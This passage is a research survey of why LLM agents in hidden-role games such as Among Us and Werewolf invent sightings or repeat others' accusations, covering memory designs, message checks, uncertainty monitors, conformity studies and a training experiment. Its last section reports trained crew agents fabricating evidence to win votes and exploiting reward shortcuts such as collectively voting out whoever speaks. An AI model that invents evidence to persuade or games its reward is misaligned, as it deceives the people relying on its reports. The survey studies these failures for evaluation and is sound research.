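The effect of the structured memory depends on whether the message check was running in the two versions with poorer memory. If it was off, the structured memory lowered hallucination from 64.5% to 26.3% and barely changed parroting, which went from 24.6% to 24.9%. The further fall in both rates came from the message check. If the check was on, about six in ten utterances still contained hallucinations, so the measure must include many errors that the check cannot catch or that the agents repeated in all three attempts.

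On either reading, better memory did not remove the error. When agents had the structured memory but not the check, about one utterance in four still counted as a hallucination. Their prompt included a verified list of their rooms and companions, so they did not need to remember anything. Agents in Yuan and colleagues' games also misreported their movements despite having a running record. Missing information probably explains many invented claims, but others occur even when the model has the correct information.

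### How much of the improvement is built in

The message check can lower the hallucination rate without making agents better at recalling the game. It blocks certain false statements before they reach the transcript, but an agent whose draft fails may still believe what it tried to say and vote accordingly. The other players never see the mistake, so they can't correct it. The agent does find out which rule it broke, but from the simulator rather than its own reasoning.

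Part of the fall may also come from how hallucination was measured. Mirakhor calls the four violations "structural hallucination". If the hallucination rate counts these same violations, blocking them automatically lowers the rate. The overlap is probably greatest for hearsay presented as first-hand experience, which fell from 2.8% to 0.4% of the crew's utterances. An agent that has only heard about an event will often claim to have seen it in a room it never visited, and the X-ray rule rejects such claims.

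The measure of hallucinations probably differs from the simulator's check on drafts. If 26.3% of drafts broke a rule and each new attempt was just as likely to break one, three drafts in a row would fail only $0.263^3 = 1.8\%$ of the time, but 7.8% of utterances in the full system still counted as hallucinations. The models may have repeated the same mistake after the simulator pointed it out. It seems more likely that the measure also includes errors the check ignores, such as a false sighting in a room the speaker did visit.

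The fall in parroting is even harder to explain, because the check contains no rule against it. The check may reduce parroting indirectly by keeping false reports out of the transcript, so other agents can't repeat them. However, accusations without a stated sighting would still get through, and others could copy those.

The low rate of rejected drafts raises further doubt. In the 6,798 games between different models, the simulator asked for a new draft on only about 6–9% of meeting turns. Each new draft can remove a hallucination from only one utterance, so a check that rejected drafts this rarely could not directly lower the hallucination rate by 18.5 percentage points. Either the models in the ablation broke the rules far more often, or the check worked mostly indirectly. Turning the check off might also have changed the agents' prompts.

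Researchers could settle much of this by saving every first draft and comparing the drafts and final messages with the trajectories, using rules written independently of the check. If the structured memory helps agents report accurately, their first drafts should contain fewer errors than drafts written with a free-form memory. If only the final messages improve, the check is hiding the errors. Separating the effects of the memory and the check would require testing both kinds of memory with and without the check.

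### What the rules may suppress

A lower rate of false statements is less useful if the group also loses true ones. An agent can pass the check most easily by saying very little, and replacing a rejected draft with a vague statement would lower the hallucination rate as much as replacing it with an accurate one. Mirakhor does not report how many true sightings or sound inferences crew members made with and without the check, so it is unknown how many were lost.

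The rules allow honest corroboration. A player who saw Green in Storage may say so even if someone else already has. The rules are more likely to hinder inference, because the rule on denials stops players from using what they saw in one room to rule someone out of another. The final stage of the debate also forbids new accusations. If a contradiction emerges late in the second stage, a player that works out what it means on its next turn can no longer name a new suspect.

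The benchmark's measure of corroboration can't show whether honest agreement survived, because it compares the sets of rooms that crew members mention. It rises as much when two players independently saw Red in Cafeteria as when one saw Red there and the other repeated the claim. Models whose crew members overlapped more in the rooms they mentioned tended to have lower ratings as crew, with a correlation of −0.42 across 20 models. But when Mirakhor recalculated the ratings, the correlation was −0.72 with one other standard method and +0.05 with another, so it's unclear whether this overlap hurts crews.

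The alibi grounding score compares the rooms a player claims to have visited with those it did visit, and it covers all 21 models playing against themselves. Crew members scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match. Omitted rooms also lower the score, and testimony is limited to a few sentences, so these scores do not mean that a third or more of the claimed rooms were false.

Small and large open models had similar average alibi scores, 0.61 for those with 3 to 4 billion parameters and 0.60 for those with 26 to 70 billion, although the larger models were better at identifying impostors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.52 but tied for the highest win rate as crew, at 86.7%. Qwen3-8B had the highest alibi score, 0.65, and won 62.5% of its games as crew. The score evidently measures something other than what makes a crew successful, and much of that could be how briefly a model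 speaks.

### Monitoring uncertainty

AmongUs-X can check messages against the truth because its simulator records where everyone was. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) monitored agents' uncertainty as they chose their actions, and restarted the conversation if the game seemed likely to fail. This intervention does not compare messages with the truth.

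The agents play a cooperative detective game with no impostor, in which they must identify a culprit from a line-up of suspects who differ in features such as clothing and mood. In a two-player version, one agent has a description of the culprit and the other has descriptions of the suspects, so they must exchange information. In another version, every agent knows the suspects but has different facts about the culprit. Any of these agents can end the game by accusing someone, even if unsure, so one confused agent can make the whole group fail.

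The agents write out some reasoning before each action. Whenever an agent names a suspect in this text, the monitor examines the probabilities that the model gave to the possible next tokens. One of its measures is entropy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. The entropy is 0 if the model is certain which of ten suspects to name, and $\log 10$, or about 2.3, if it considers all ten equally likely. Barbi and colleagues use two other statistics that describe the shape of the distribution. They trained a small classifier on earlier games to estimate the chance of success from the highest values in a turn and the number of turns played. If this estimate falls below a threshold, the game restarts and the agents lose everything they have said.

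Allowing each monitor one restart increased the share of two-player games in which the agents found the culprit. The gain was 6.1 percentage points for GPT-4o, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 70B and 10.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B, all models from 2024. In the version where every agent can accuse, the gains were 4.1, 7.0 and 4.5 points respectively. A second restart raised the average gain in the two-player version from 9.0 to 11.8 points but did not help in the other version.

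Barbi and colleagues report that their monitors caught agents that had hallucinated information in the shared channel. A false message there can't be a strategic lie, since all the agents want to find the same culprit. But the success rate measures whether they found the culprit, not how many false messages they sent. A restart also removes true messages and gives the group another chance, so better results do not necessarily mean fewer hallucinations. However, the researchers' further tests indicated that a strong monitor was needed, which makes it less likely that the extra chance alone explains the gains.

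Restarting the whole game would not suit a hidden-role game in which a player has already died. Barbi and colleagues faced a similar problem in a fishing simulation, where agents can't put back the fish they have caught. They restarted only the latest discussion, and the agents held it again without knowing about the restart. A meeting in Among Us could be restarted in the same way.

The method for detecting invented claims looks for uncertainty, which is its main weakness. It might detect an agent that can't decide between Storage and Electrical, but not one that confidently names the wrong room. Researchers could use this difference to study why agents invent things, by recording the entropy when an agent names a room in its alibi and then comparing the alibi with the log. High entropy before false answers would suggest that agents were guessing because they lacked information, while low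 entropy would suggest that they had misread their records or adopted a false report as their own.

### Summaries and the source of a claim

In Werewolf, an agent's memory consists largely of what other players have said, so the agent needs to track who said what. *Enhancing Consistency of Werewolf AI through Dialogue Summarization and Persona Information* (Tanaka, Kaneko and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built for a 2024 contest in which five language-model agents play a short game of Werewolf. These agents summarise each day's discussion player by player.

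At the end of each day, a language model receives the transcript and lists each player's claims. The prompt asks it to include any role the player claimed to have checked, whom the player suspects and why, and any contradictions. The next day's prompts include this summary instead of the earlier transcript, along with the current day's discussion word for word. Tanaka and colleagues used summaries to save time and money, and to stop greetings and repeated remarks from distracting the agents.

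Arranging the summary by player helps to preserve the source of each claim, which is lost when a general summary records only that someone has claimed to be the seer. In one of the printed games, the real seer disputes a claim to be the seer that another player made the day before. The agent therefore still knew what was claimed and who claimed it, most likely from the summary.

The format can still lose important information, as the example in the paper's summary prompt shows. One entry records that Agent 2 suspects Agent 4 because of contradictions in Agent 4's statements. The entry for Agent 3 reads "Suspected to be the Werewolf due to repeating content from other players' statements." It doesn't name the accuser, so an agent reading it the next day can't tell whether the suspicion came from a trustworthy player, the werewolf, or the model that wrote the summary. The example also presents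 parroting as a sign of guilt, though villagers with nothing to report may parrot too.

The summary also need not record who spoke first. If Agent 2 accuses Agent 4 and Agent 5 repeats the accusation, the summary lists a suspicion of Agent 4 under both Agent 2 and Agent 5. A reader could take these for two independent judgements. The agents' reasons might show that Agent 5 was repeating Agent 2, but only if the summary preserves them in enough detail.

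Tanaka and colleagues illustrate their method with a game log and do not compare agents with and without summaries, so they can't show whether the summaries reduce false or parroted claims. They judge whether agents remain consistent, but a consistent agent can still make false claims. A werewolf can tell the same lie on both days, and a villager can invent something on the first day and repeat it from the summary on the second.

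## Experiments on why agents repeat and believe earlier claims

Suppose Blue tells a meeting that it saw Red leave Medbay, and Pink, who was elsewhere, then says that Red is the impostor. Pink may have repeated a name that was prominent in the text, gone along with the group, found Blue credible, or already suspected Red. The transcript looks the same in all four cases. Researchers have tested these explanations mainly with quiz questions, where they know the right answer and can add, remove or reword what other agents say.

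### Four explanations of a repeated claim

Copying means that the model continues a pattern in the preceding text, so a name that has just appeared several times is more likely to be the next one it produces. Conformity means that a speaker shifts its stated answer towards what others have said, whether or not they persuaded it. If conformity explains the repetition, the number or status of the speakers should matter more than their evidence. Reasonable trust means weighing a report by what the witness could have seen and whether it might be lying. Independent arrival means that the second player would have named Red even without the earlier claim.

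To separate these explanations, a researcher could return to Pink's turn in a saved game and change only Blue's message.

| Explanation | Blue's message removed | Blue's message altered | Same message from another speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Pink rarely names Red | Pink follows a new name, whatever reason comes with it | Little change |
| Conformity | Pink rarely names Red | Pink follows a new name, especially if several players use it | Depends on the speaker's status and how many others agree |
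| Reasonable trust | Pink rarely names Red | Pink follows a new name only if the report is still plausible | Depends on whether the speaker could have seen Red and seems honest |
| Independent arrival | Pink still names Red | Pink still names Red | No change |

Removing the earlier message shows whether an agent would make the same claim on its own, but it can't separate copying, conformity and trust, because all three depend on that message. To separate them, researchers have to change the message or its speaker. An agent may also combine them, for example by trusting a witness more readily because others have already agreed with it.

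Even independent arrival may add little evidence when the same model plays both agents, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the reliability of $N$ votes when each is right with probability $p$ and the average correlation between them is $\rho$. The variance of the share of correct votes is

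$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

By this measure, five votes with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to $5/(1+4\times 0.5)\approx 1.7$ independent votes. Five players could therefore suspect Red without hearing one another and still provide less evidence than two independent votes.

### Removing the speaker, then the message

In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) kept a repeated answer in the prompt but removed the people giving it. They asked six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters a multiple-choice question, inserted a short block of text, and asked again. In the main test, the inserted text was six lines asserting the wrong option that the model had ranked most likely.

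| Text between the two answers | Share of correct answers the model gave up |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| The wrong answer six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The wrong answer from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| The wrong answer from named peers in a conversational style | 66.8% |
| The wrong answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

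Most of the effect remained when the claims had no speaker, and adding ordinary speakers did not increase it. If a benchmark had tested only claims from named peers, its results would have made the whole effect look like conformity.

Part of the 66.5% reflects disruption rather than persuasion. When all six lines asserted the correct answer, the models still abandoned it in 25.7% of the cases where they had started with it.

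Simple copying doesn't explain the results well either. Rewording each line differently left the rate almost unchanged, at 65.9%, while asserting an option that did not exist lowered it to 15.2%. The effect was also much weaker when the prompt attributed the answer to a random string than when it named a source such as a person or a database. The models seem to have treated an asserted answer as evidence even when no one vouched for it, without the checks that would make trusting it reasonable.

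Hu and Qu also found that repeating one line could persuade a model more than adding speakers with different names. When the models explained their new answers, they rarely mentioned the text that had changed them. If agents in a meeting behave the same way, they may leave out the source of a suspicion without trying to pass it off as their own.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, also tested agents that received no message. Five GPT-4o agents first answered difficult multiple-choice questions separately. When they disagreed on a question, each agent answered it again under three conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with the others' answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 combinations of agent and question.

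Agents changed their answer in 37% of these combinations without seeing anything from their peers. In 960 (29.3%) of the remaining 3,277, they adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. In another 487, they adopted a peer's answer only when it came with reasoning.

The 29.3% may still include some changes that happened by chance. Hao and colleagues tested each agent once without peers, so an agent that kept its answer on that attempt might have changed it on the next. On another set of questions, identical first-round calls to GPT-4o gave different answers in 22.4% of comparisons. Because the agents already disagreed on these questions, a random change could easily match a peer's answer. Repeating the test without peers would show how often this happens.

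Strict conformity sometimes helped. Of the 960 adoptions, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In 49.2% of the stable cases that began with a wrong answer, no peer had the right one, so the agent could not have corrected its answer by adopting a peer's.

Another experiment tested how the number of correct peers affected an agent's accuracy. When none of its four peers gave the right answer, GPT-4o was correct 5.6% of the time. Accuracy rose to 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. If meetings work similarly, a lone witness will struggle to persuade a listener who also hears from three mistaken players, even if those three are repeating a single source.

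The reasons given with an answer can also affect whether an agent accepts it. In 500 cases chosen because agents had seemed easy to mislead, a single peer's wrong answer persuaded GPT-4o 64.4% of the time. Adding plausible but wrong reasoning raised this to 87.0%, and adding generic text that did nothing to solve the problem raised it to 78.2%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the bare answer in 20.0% of cases, the answer with generic text in 11.8%, and the answer with wrong reasoning in 37.2%. Only DeepSeek discounted the empty reasoning, as an agent with reasonable trust would. The messages with better arguments were also longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning quality.

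### Trusting the accuser or the accusation

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how listeners respond to accusations in Werewolf. They had language models play 200 seven-player games and used Claude Opus 4.6 to identify messages in which one player suspected or accused another, which yielded 1,224 messages. Claude's labels matched those of two human annotators on 144 of 150 messages.

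The researchers then showed the games to 29 open models with 1 to 120 billion parameters. They tested some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 40 configurations. For each message, the model took the place of a surviving player on the village side and received everything that player could have known. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village-side) to +3 (strongly wolf-side). It then read the message and its earlier ratings, and reported how far each rating should move, again from −3 to +3.

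A direct accusation raised the models' suspicion of its target by an average of 0.98 points when the accuser was a villager and 0.74 when it was a werewolf. Milder expressions of suspicion had about half the effect or less. Accusing someone also lowered the models' suspicion of the accuser, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 for werewolves.

The effect on the target depended strongly on how much the model already trusted the accuser. The table shows how suspicion of the target changed when the accuser was a werewolf. The last row comes from a preliminary test of six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

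| Observer models | Accuser trusted | Neutral | Accuser distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 5–9 billion | +1.18 | +0.37 | +0.26 |
| 10–29 billion | +0.97 | +0.62 | +0.15 |
| 30 billion or more | +1.00 | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| Six closed models | +0.81 | +0.05 | −0.62 |

These differences are evidence against simple copying, which should depend little on who makes the accusation. The closed models became less suspicious of someone accused by a player they distrusted, which is sensible because a werewolf has a reason to accuse villagers. The smallest models still became more suspicious of the accused, and even became less suspicious of an already distrusted werewolf who made the accusation, which is hard to explain as reasonable trust.

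Across the 40 open configurations, trusted accusers had almost the same effect whether they were villagers (+0.94) or werewolves (+0.96). Yang and colleagues conclude that models accept a trusted player's accusation without considering that it may be mistaken or deceptive. But the observer doesn't know the accuser's role, so even a perfect reasoner might respond the same way to two players it trusts equally. The effect is too large only if trusted accusers are right less often than it implies.

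The experiment also didn't assign the same message to different speakers. The observer may have trusted some players because they gave better reasons, which may also have made their accusations more convincing. Swapping the speakers' names and histories while keeping the accusation fixed would be a cleaner test. Showing a model its earlier rating may also anchor its response, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

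The measure covers what a listener believes but not what it says next. A player might become more suspicious of Red without repeating the accusation, or repeat it even though its suspicion hasn't increased.

### Agreeing without being persuaded

Researchers who study debates between agents often call uncritical agreement sycophancy. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define it as an agent agreeing excessively with another agent and putting harmony ahead of its own task. For example, a debater should keep a correct answer when others disagree, and a judge should assess arguments regardless of how polished they sound.

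One of their measures is the disagreement collapse rate. Let $P_0$ be the questions on which the agents disagree at first and at least one is right, and let $C$ be the questions on which all agents finally agree on the right answer. The rate for debates without a judge is

$$\mathrm{DCR}=\frac{|P_0\setminus C|}{|P_0|}.$$

The name is misleading because the measure also counts debates that end in disagreement. If one agent is right and the other keeps a wrong answer, the rate rises even though neither has adopted the other's answer. When two agents answered commonsense questions, the rate ranged from 80% to 86%, but these figures alone don't show how often an agent abandoned a correct answer.

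The negative agreement rate measures how often an agent gives up a correct position during a disagreement. The sycophancy score comes from a judge model, GPT-5-mini, which rates each agent from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for purely echoing others. On the commonsense questions, agents that gave up correct positions more often also received higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.902 across settings.

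Yao and colleagues interpret this correlation as evidence that agents abandon correct answers through superficial agreement. However, the judge is instructed to look for agents that changed their responses to match others without independent reasoning, so an agent that drops a correct answer for a peer's wrong one is likely to score highly on both measures. The correlation is weak evidence of whether the agent valued harmony or found the wrong answer convincing.

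An agent's activations can also be used to check whether what it says differs from what it has worked out. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open models questions that require an unstated intermediate step. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model must first identify Spain. The agent answered once alone and again after three scripted peers had all given the same wrong answer, such as Rome. None of these answers had to mention Spain or Italy.

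Ni and Zou used a Jacobian lens to examine the agent's activations just as it began its second answer. This method estimates from a model's intermediate layers which words the model is likely to produce. They measured how often the original intermediate step ranked among the 100 most likely tokens, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity. A score of 0 means the original step ranked there no more often than the unrelated entity, and the highest possible score is 1.

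The researchers repeated the test but hid the agent's own first answer from it. The scores in the table cover only agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Trace of original step | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace of original step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
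| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Agents of all four models that gave in still represented the premise of their first answer when that answer was hidden. They could not have copied the premise from the answer, so they must have worked it out again from the question. The scores are hard to compare between models because the layers examined differ.

A trace does not prove that the agent privately believed its first answer, because agents that gave in also represented an intermediate step associated with their peers' answer. Ni and Zou strengthened the original step in the activations of agents that had given in. The original answer then became the most likely continuation in 41% of tests with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% when they strengthened an unrelated step. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%, and strengthening the original step had no effect in Gemma or Llama. The retained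 step could therefore still affect the answer in one or two of the models, but perhaps not in the others.

A missing trace is even weaker evidence of what an agent believes. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer regardless of their own view, the trace nearly vanished in three of the four models, even though the agents had no reason to change their minds.

Hiding the first answer made three of the models give in more often, with the largest increase in Qwen3.5-4B. The same three also gave in more often when they had not answered before hearing their peers, as when a player speaks late in a meeting. These results suggest an experiment for hidden-role games in which every player writes down its account before the discussion and keeps it in its prompt. This might help some models resist false accusations, but Llama gave in less often when its first answer was hidden,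 so the benefit could depend on the model.

### From quiz answers to reports of observation

Choosing a suspect is like answering a multiple-choice question with one option for each living player. Debates over quiz questions are therefore a reasonable guide to how easily an agent might adopt an accusation, especially when it has seen no relevant evidence, but they are less useful for judging whether it should.

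In a quiz experiment, every agent has the same question and can try to solve it. A peer's answer may reveal a mistake, but the peer usually has no evidence that the others lack. In a meeting, Blue may be the only surviving player who saw Red leave Medbay. A crew member that changes its vote after hearing Blue's account could be reasoning well, even though the same change would count as conformity in a quiz experiment.

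Players also have the best evidence about themselves. If Green's record places it in Storage, another player's confidence gives Green no reason to say it was in Cafeteria. The quiz results show that agents can abandon a correct answer under pressure, but not whether an agent would override a written record of its own movements. To test that, other players would have to contradict the agent's location while its record remained in the prompt.

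The biggest gap in the quiz experiments is that none of them measures how often an agent turns "Blue saw Red" into "I saw Red". An agent that changes its answer from A to B has adopted someone else's conclusion, but it hasn't claimed to have witnessed anything. The experiments suggest possible causes of parroted accusations, but provide much weaker evidence about hallucinated sightings.

Lying makes the comparison harder still, because quiz agents in an ordinary debate may be wrong but have no secret role that rewards misleading the group. Trusting a fluent, confident peer may do little harm when peers are honest and much more when one is an impostor. In the Werewolf study, which covers this problem, the closed models were far better than the small open ones at discounting distrusted accusers. Most of the quiz results come from GPT-4o or from models with fewer than 10 billion parameters,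 so current leading models may give in to peers less easily.

### What two echoes do to the odds

A listener who treats repetitions of a claim as independent testimony becomes far too confident in it, and even one who partly discounts the repetitions can be misled. For example, suppose a crew member faces five other players, one of whom is the impostor. Red, one of the five, starts with a 20% chance of being the impostor, or odds of 1 to 4.

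Blue then accuses Red. Blue is four times as likely to do this if Red is guilty as if Red is innocent, so the probability that Red is guilty rises to 50%. Green and Pink, who saw nothing, repeat the accusation, and would have done so whether or not Red was guilty.

| How the listener treats the two echoes | Odds of guilt | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| As repetitions of Blue's evidence | 1 to 1 | 50% |
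| As half an independent accusation each | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| As two further independent accusations | 16 to 1 | 94% |

For the last row, the listener multiplies the odds by four three times, which gives $\tfrac14\times4^3=16$. A group that ejected Red on this basis would expect to be wrong about one time in 17, but it would actually eject an innocent player half the time.

*Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers in data fusion call this error "data incest" when agents reuse one another's reports. It also cites Gao and colleagues, who found that language models count a restated copy as a fraction of a new observation unless prompted otherwise. In the middle row, two copies that add no information raise confidence from 50% to 80%, even though each counts for only half a new observation.

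Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether it helps to tell agents to count each source only once. They used problems where they could calculate the correct probability exactly. Each problem had two sources, and each source produced three reports that were right 65% of the time. Reports from the same source ranged from independent observations to exact copies, and the prompt stated how strongly they depended on one another.

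When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems and gave worse answers as a result. Their mean squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044. Both had been almost exactly right before, so their typical error with the instruction was about 21 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse with the instruction when the reports were independent, but better when they were copies.

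Corroboration in a meeting can fall between pure echo and full independence. Green and Pink might each have caught a poor glimpse of the same figure leaving Medbay, so whatever misled one could also have misled the other. Suppose each of the three accusers is right 80% of the time and the correlation between any two being right is 0.5. The model of Shao and colleagues then gives a probability of about 61% that Red is guilty. A listener that treated Green and Pink as echoes would be slightly too cautious, while one that treated them as independent would be far too confident.

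The prompts in this experiment gave the models each report's source and how dependent the reports were, an advantage that players lack. A crew member usually has to work out whether Green saw something or only heard about it from Blue.

### Measuring repetition in a transcript

Researchers have several ways to measure how closely one message follows another. Measures of word overlap count shared words or sequences. One of the best known is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has $L$ words and the messages have $m$ and $n$, a common version of the score is

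$$F=\frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

If Blue has said, "I saw Red leave Medbay," the score ranks four possible replies in an order that has little to do with parroting.

| Later message | ROUGE-L | What it could be |
|---|---|---|
| "I saw Red leave Medbay" | 1.00 | Honest corroboration or a false claim to have seen it |
| "I never saw Red leave Medbay" | 0.91 | Disagreement |
| "Blue says it saw Red leave Medbay" | 0.67 | Credited hearsay |
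| "The impostor is Red" | 0.22 | Parroted accusation |

Measures of similarity in meaning convert each message into a list of numbers called an embedding and compare the lists, usually by the angle between them. They can detect a paraphrase that shares few words with the original. But two witnesses' honest accounts of the same event will also score highly, and so may a claim and its denial, because they share a subject.

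In *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025) used both kinds of measure on 7,500 simulated discussions. In each discussion, two, three or five models read an online comment. Each model proposed a short label for the comment's theme, and the group then revised the labels over one to five rounds. Word overlap between the models' labels generally increased as they talked.

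Two discussions that the researchers examined closely show that a rise in ROUGE-L score reveals little about quality. The score rose by 0.61 in the less successful discussion, where five different labels collapsed into "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique", which lost some of the original distinctions. It rose by only 0.45 in the other, where the models settled on a clear label, "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes in Media".

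In the successful one, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 both proposed the label "Challenging Sexist Stereotypes" before any discussion. Neither had seen the other's label, so their perfect overlap score involved no copying. Two crew members who witness the same killing could similarly describe it in the same words without copying each other.

Parfenova and colleagues also estimated which models influenced others by comparing each model's label with its peers' labels from the previous round. This comparison accounts for the order of events, but the models were all labelling the same comment and would have produced similar labels even without influencing each other. A fairer estimate would subtract the similarity between models that read the same comment in separate discussions.

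Yuan and colleagues use order of first mention to identify accusations derived from testimony. That order can rule out copying from a player who hasn't spoken yet, but it can't establish that a later accusation was copied from an earlier one.

Replaying the meeting would provide more direct evidence. A researcher could run Pink's turn many times with Blue's accusation and many times without it, then calculate

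$$\Delta=P(\text{Pink names Red}\mid\text{accusation present})-P(\text{Pink names Red}\mid\text{accusation removed}).$$

If Pink named Red in 45 of 50 replays with the accusation and 40 of 50 without it, $\Delta$ would be only 10 percentage points, and Pink would usually have reached the same conclusion alone. A large $\Delta$ would show that Pink relied on Blue's message, but it wouldn't establish parroting, because credited hearsay depends on that message just as much. The researcher would also have to check what Pink saw and whether it credited Blue.

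## Training experiments and the incentive to invent evidence

Replaying a meeting with and without one message shows how much that message changed what another player did. Sarkar and colleagues built a similar comparison into training, rewarding a crew member's message according to how far it moved the crew's suspicions towards the real impostor. Their agents won far more games and named the impostor more often, but they sometimes supported correct accusations with invented evidence. The reward plausibly caused this, because it depended on whom the listeners suspected and not on whether the speaker told the truth.

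### How the crew learned to listen and speak

Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV, an open language model that needs the same amount of computation for each token however long the text is. This mattered because one player's history could run to tens of thousands of tokens. Most experiments used the version with 1.5 billion parameters. Four crew members and one impostor played on grids of three, four or six rooms.

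In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model plays many games, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. Here the crew received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with extra rewards for completing tasks. These rewards provide very little information about any single message, since a crew member can vote correctly and still lose. When Sarkar and colleagues took a model that could already identify impostors and trained it on these rewards alone, it soon lost that ability and voted for all players with equal probability.

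They therefore added two training signals. Before the discussion and between messages, the environment asked each living crew member whom it would vote for and recorded the probability it gave to every player. The answers had no effect on the game. If $\pi(q\mid\tau)$ is the probability that a crew member with history $\tau$ gives to the true impostor $q$, the listening loss is

$$L_{\text{listen}}=-\log \pi(q\mid\tau).$$

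Training reduces the loss, which is 1.61 when a crew member gives the impostor a probability of 0.2 and 0.69 when it gives a probability of 0.5. Because the history includes the discussion so far, the model learns which observations and messages point to the impostor.

The second signal rewards speaking. Let $C_t$ be the living crew members at time $t$, and $t'$ the time of the previous survey. The crew member who has just spoken receives

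$$r_t=B_t-B_{t'},\qquad B_t=\sum_{k\in C_t}\pi^k(q\mid\tau_t^k).$$

The impostor's training uses the same quantity with the sign reversed, so it gains when the crew's belief in its guilt falls.

Agents trained this way exploit shortcuts that raise the reward. When all the crew members learned at once, they sometimes all learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke, who was always the impostor. Sarkar and colleagues stopped this by giving one crew member a fixed model trained only to listen. They also penalised the agents for drifting too far from the original model's English, because otherwise the discussions turned into random tokens.

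### What an invented sighting earns

Suppose one crew member is dead and the other three give Red, the impostor, probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2. Green says it saw Red walking away from the body, and the probabilities rise to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. The total rises from 0.9 to 1.8, so Green's reward is 0.9. Green would get the same reward whether it saw Red, misremembered the scene or made the sighting up, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the message matches Green's trajectory.

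The formula does depend on who the impostor is. If Green invents a sighting of innocent Pink, the listeners will probably become less suspicious of Red, and Green will lose reward. What follows is an inference from the formula, not a finding of the study. Say that a convincing accusation gains $g$ if it names the impostor and costs $\ell$ if it doesn't. A speaker whose suspect is guilty with probability $p$ can expect to gain from the accusation if

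$$pg-(1-p)\ell>0,\quad\text{that is, if}\quad p>\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}.$$

When the possible gain and loss are equal, a speaker can expect to gain from accusing a suspect only if the suspect is more likely guilty than not. The reward therefore discourages wild accusations. But a speaker with good reason to suspect Red has an incentive to add whatever details will convince the others, and an invented sighting may be more convincing than an honest "Red's route looks odd to me".

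The total also includes the speaker's own belief. If the first of the three probabilities is Green's, then 0.3 of Green's reward comes from its own increased suspicion of Red. An agent could in principle earn some reward by inventing a sighting that nobody else believes, as long as reading its own statement makes it more suspicious. Sarkar and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

### When an echo pays

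The same formula suggests when parroting would be worthwhile. In the table, Pink saw nothing and repeats Green's accusation. The numbers are illustrative.

| Message | Total belief before | Total belief after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green reports a sighting, real or invented | 0.9 | 1.8 | +0.9 |
| Pink repeats it, and listeners recognise the echo | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Pink repeats it, and listeners count a second witness | 1.8 | 2.35 | +0.55 |
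| Pink repeats it when everyone is already almost sure | 2.8 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| Pink repeats it after Red's denial has lowered the total | 1.2 | 1.8 | +0.6 |

An echo earns little if the listeners are already convinced or know that it adds nothing. It earns more when they mistake it for new evidence, as models in the quiz experiments often seemed to do with repeated answers. An echo can also earn a reward after a denial, as in the last row, where Pink earns 0.6 for returning the group to where it was before Red spoke.

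Pink's wording changes its reward only by influencing the listeners. If "I saw Red too" persuades them more than "Green says it saw Red", the reward favours claiming the sighting over citing Green. The listening loss may counter this, because it trains listeners to disregard messages that don't help them find the impostor. Which effect is stronger would depend on how well the listeners learn to recognise a claim copied from another agent.

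### What the trained agents said

Before training, the RWKV models won less than 20% of games, even with 7 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the win rate considerably, and the full method roughly doubled it from there. Most of the additional gain came from the listening loss. The speaking reward added relatively little, and agents trained without it already shared their suspicions in coherent messages.

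The untrained model's messages were mostly unfocused. It hallucinated a wider game around the one it was playing and role-played a crew member. Crew members trained with the full method often accused the impostor directly or made statements that resembled the environment's descriptions of what players could see. Sarkar and colleagues write that the crew sometimes lied, often by making up evidence and saying whatever would convince the others to eject the real impostor.

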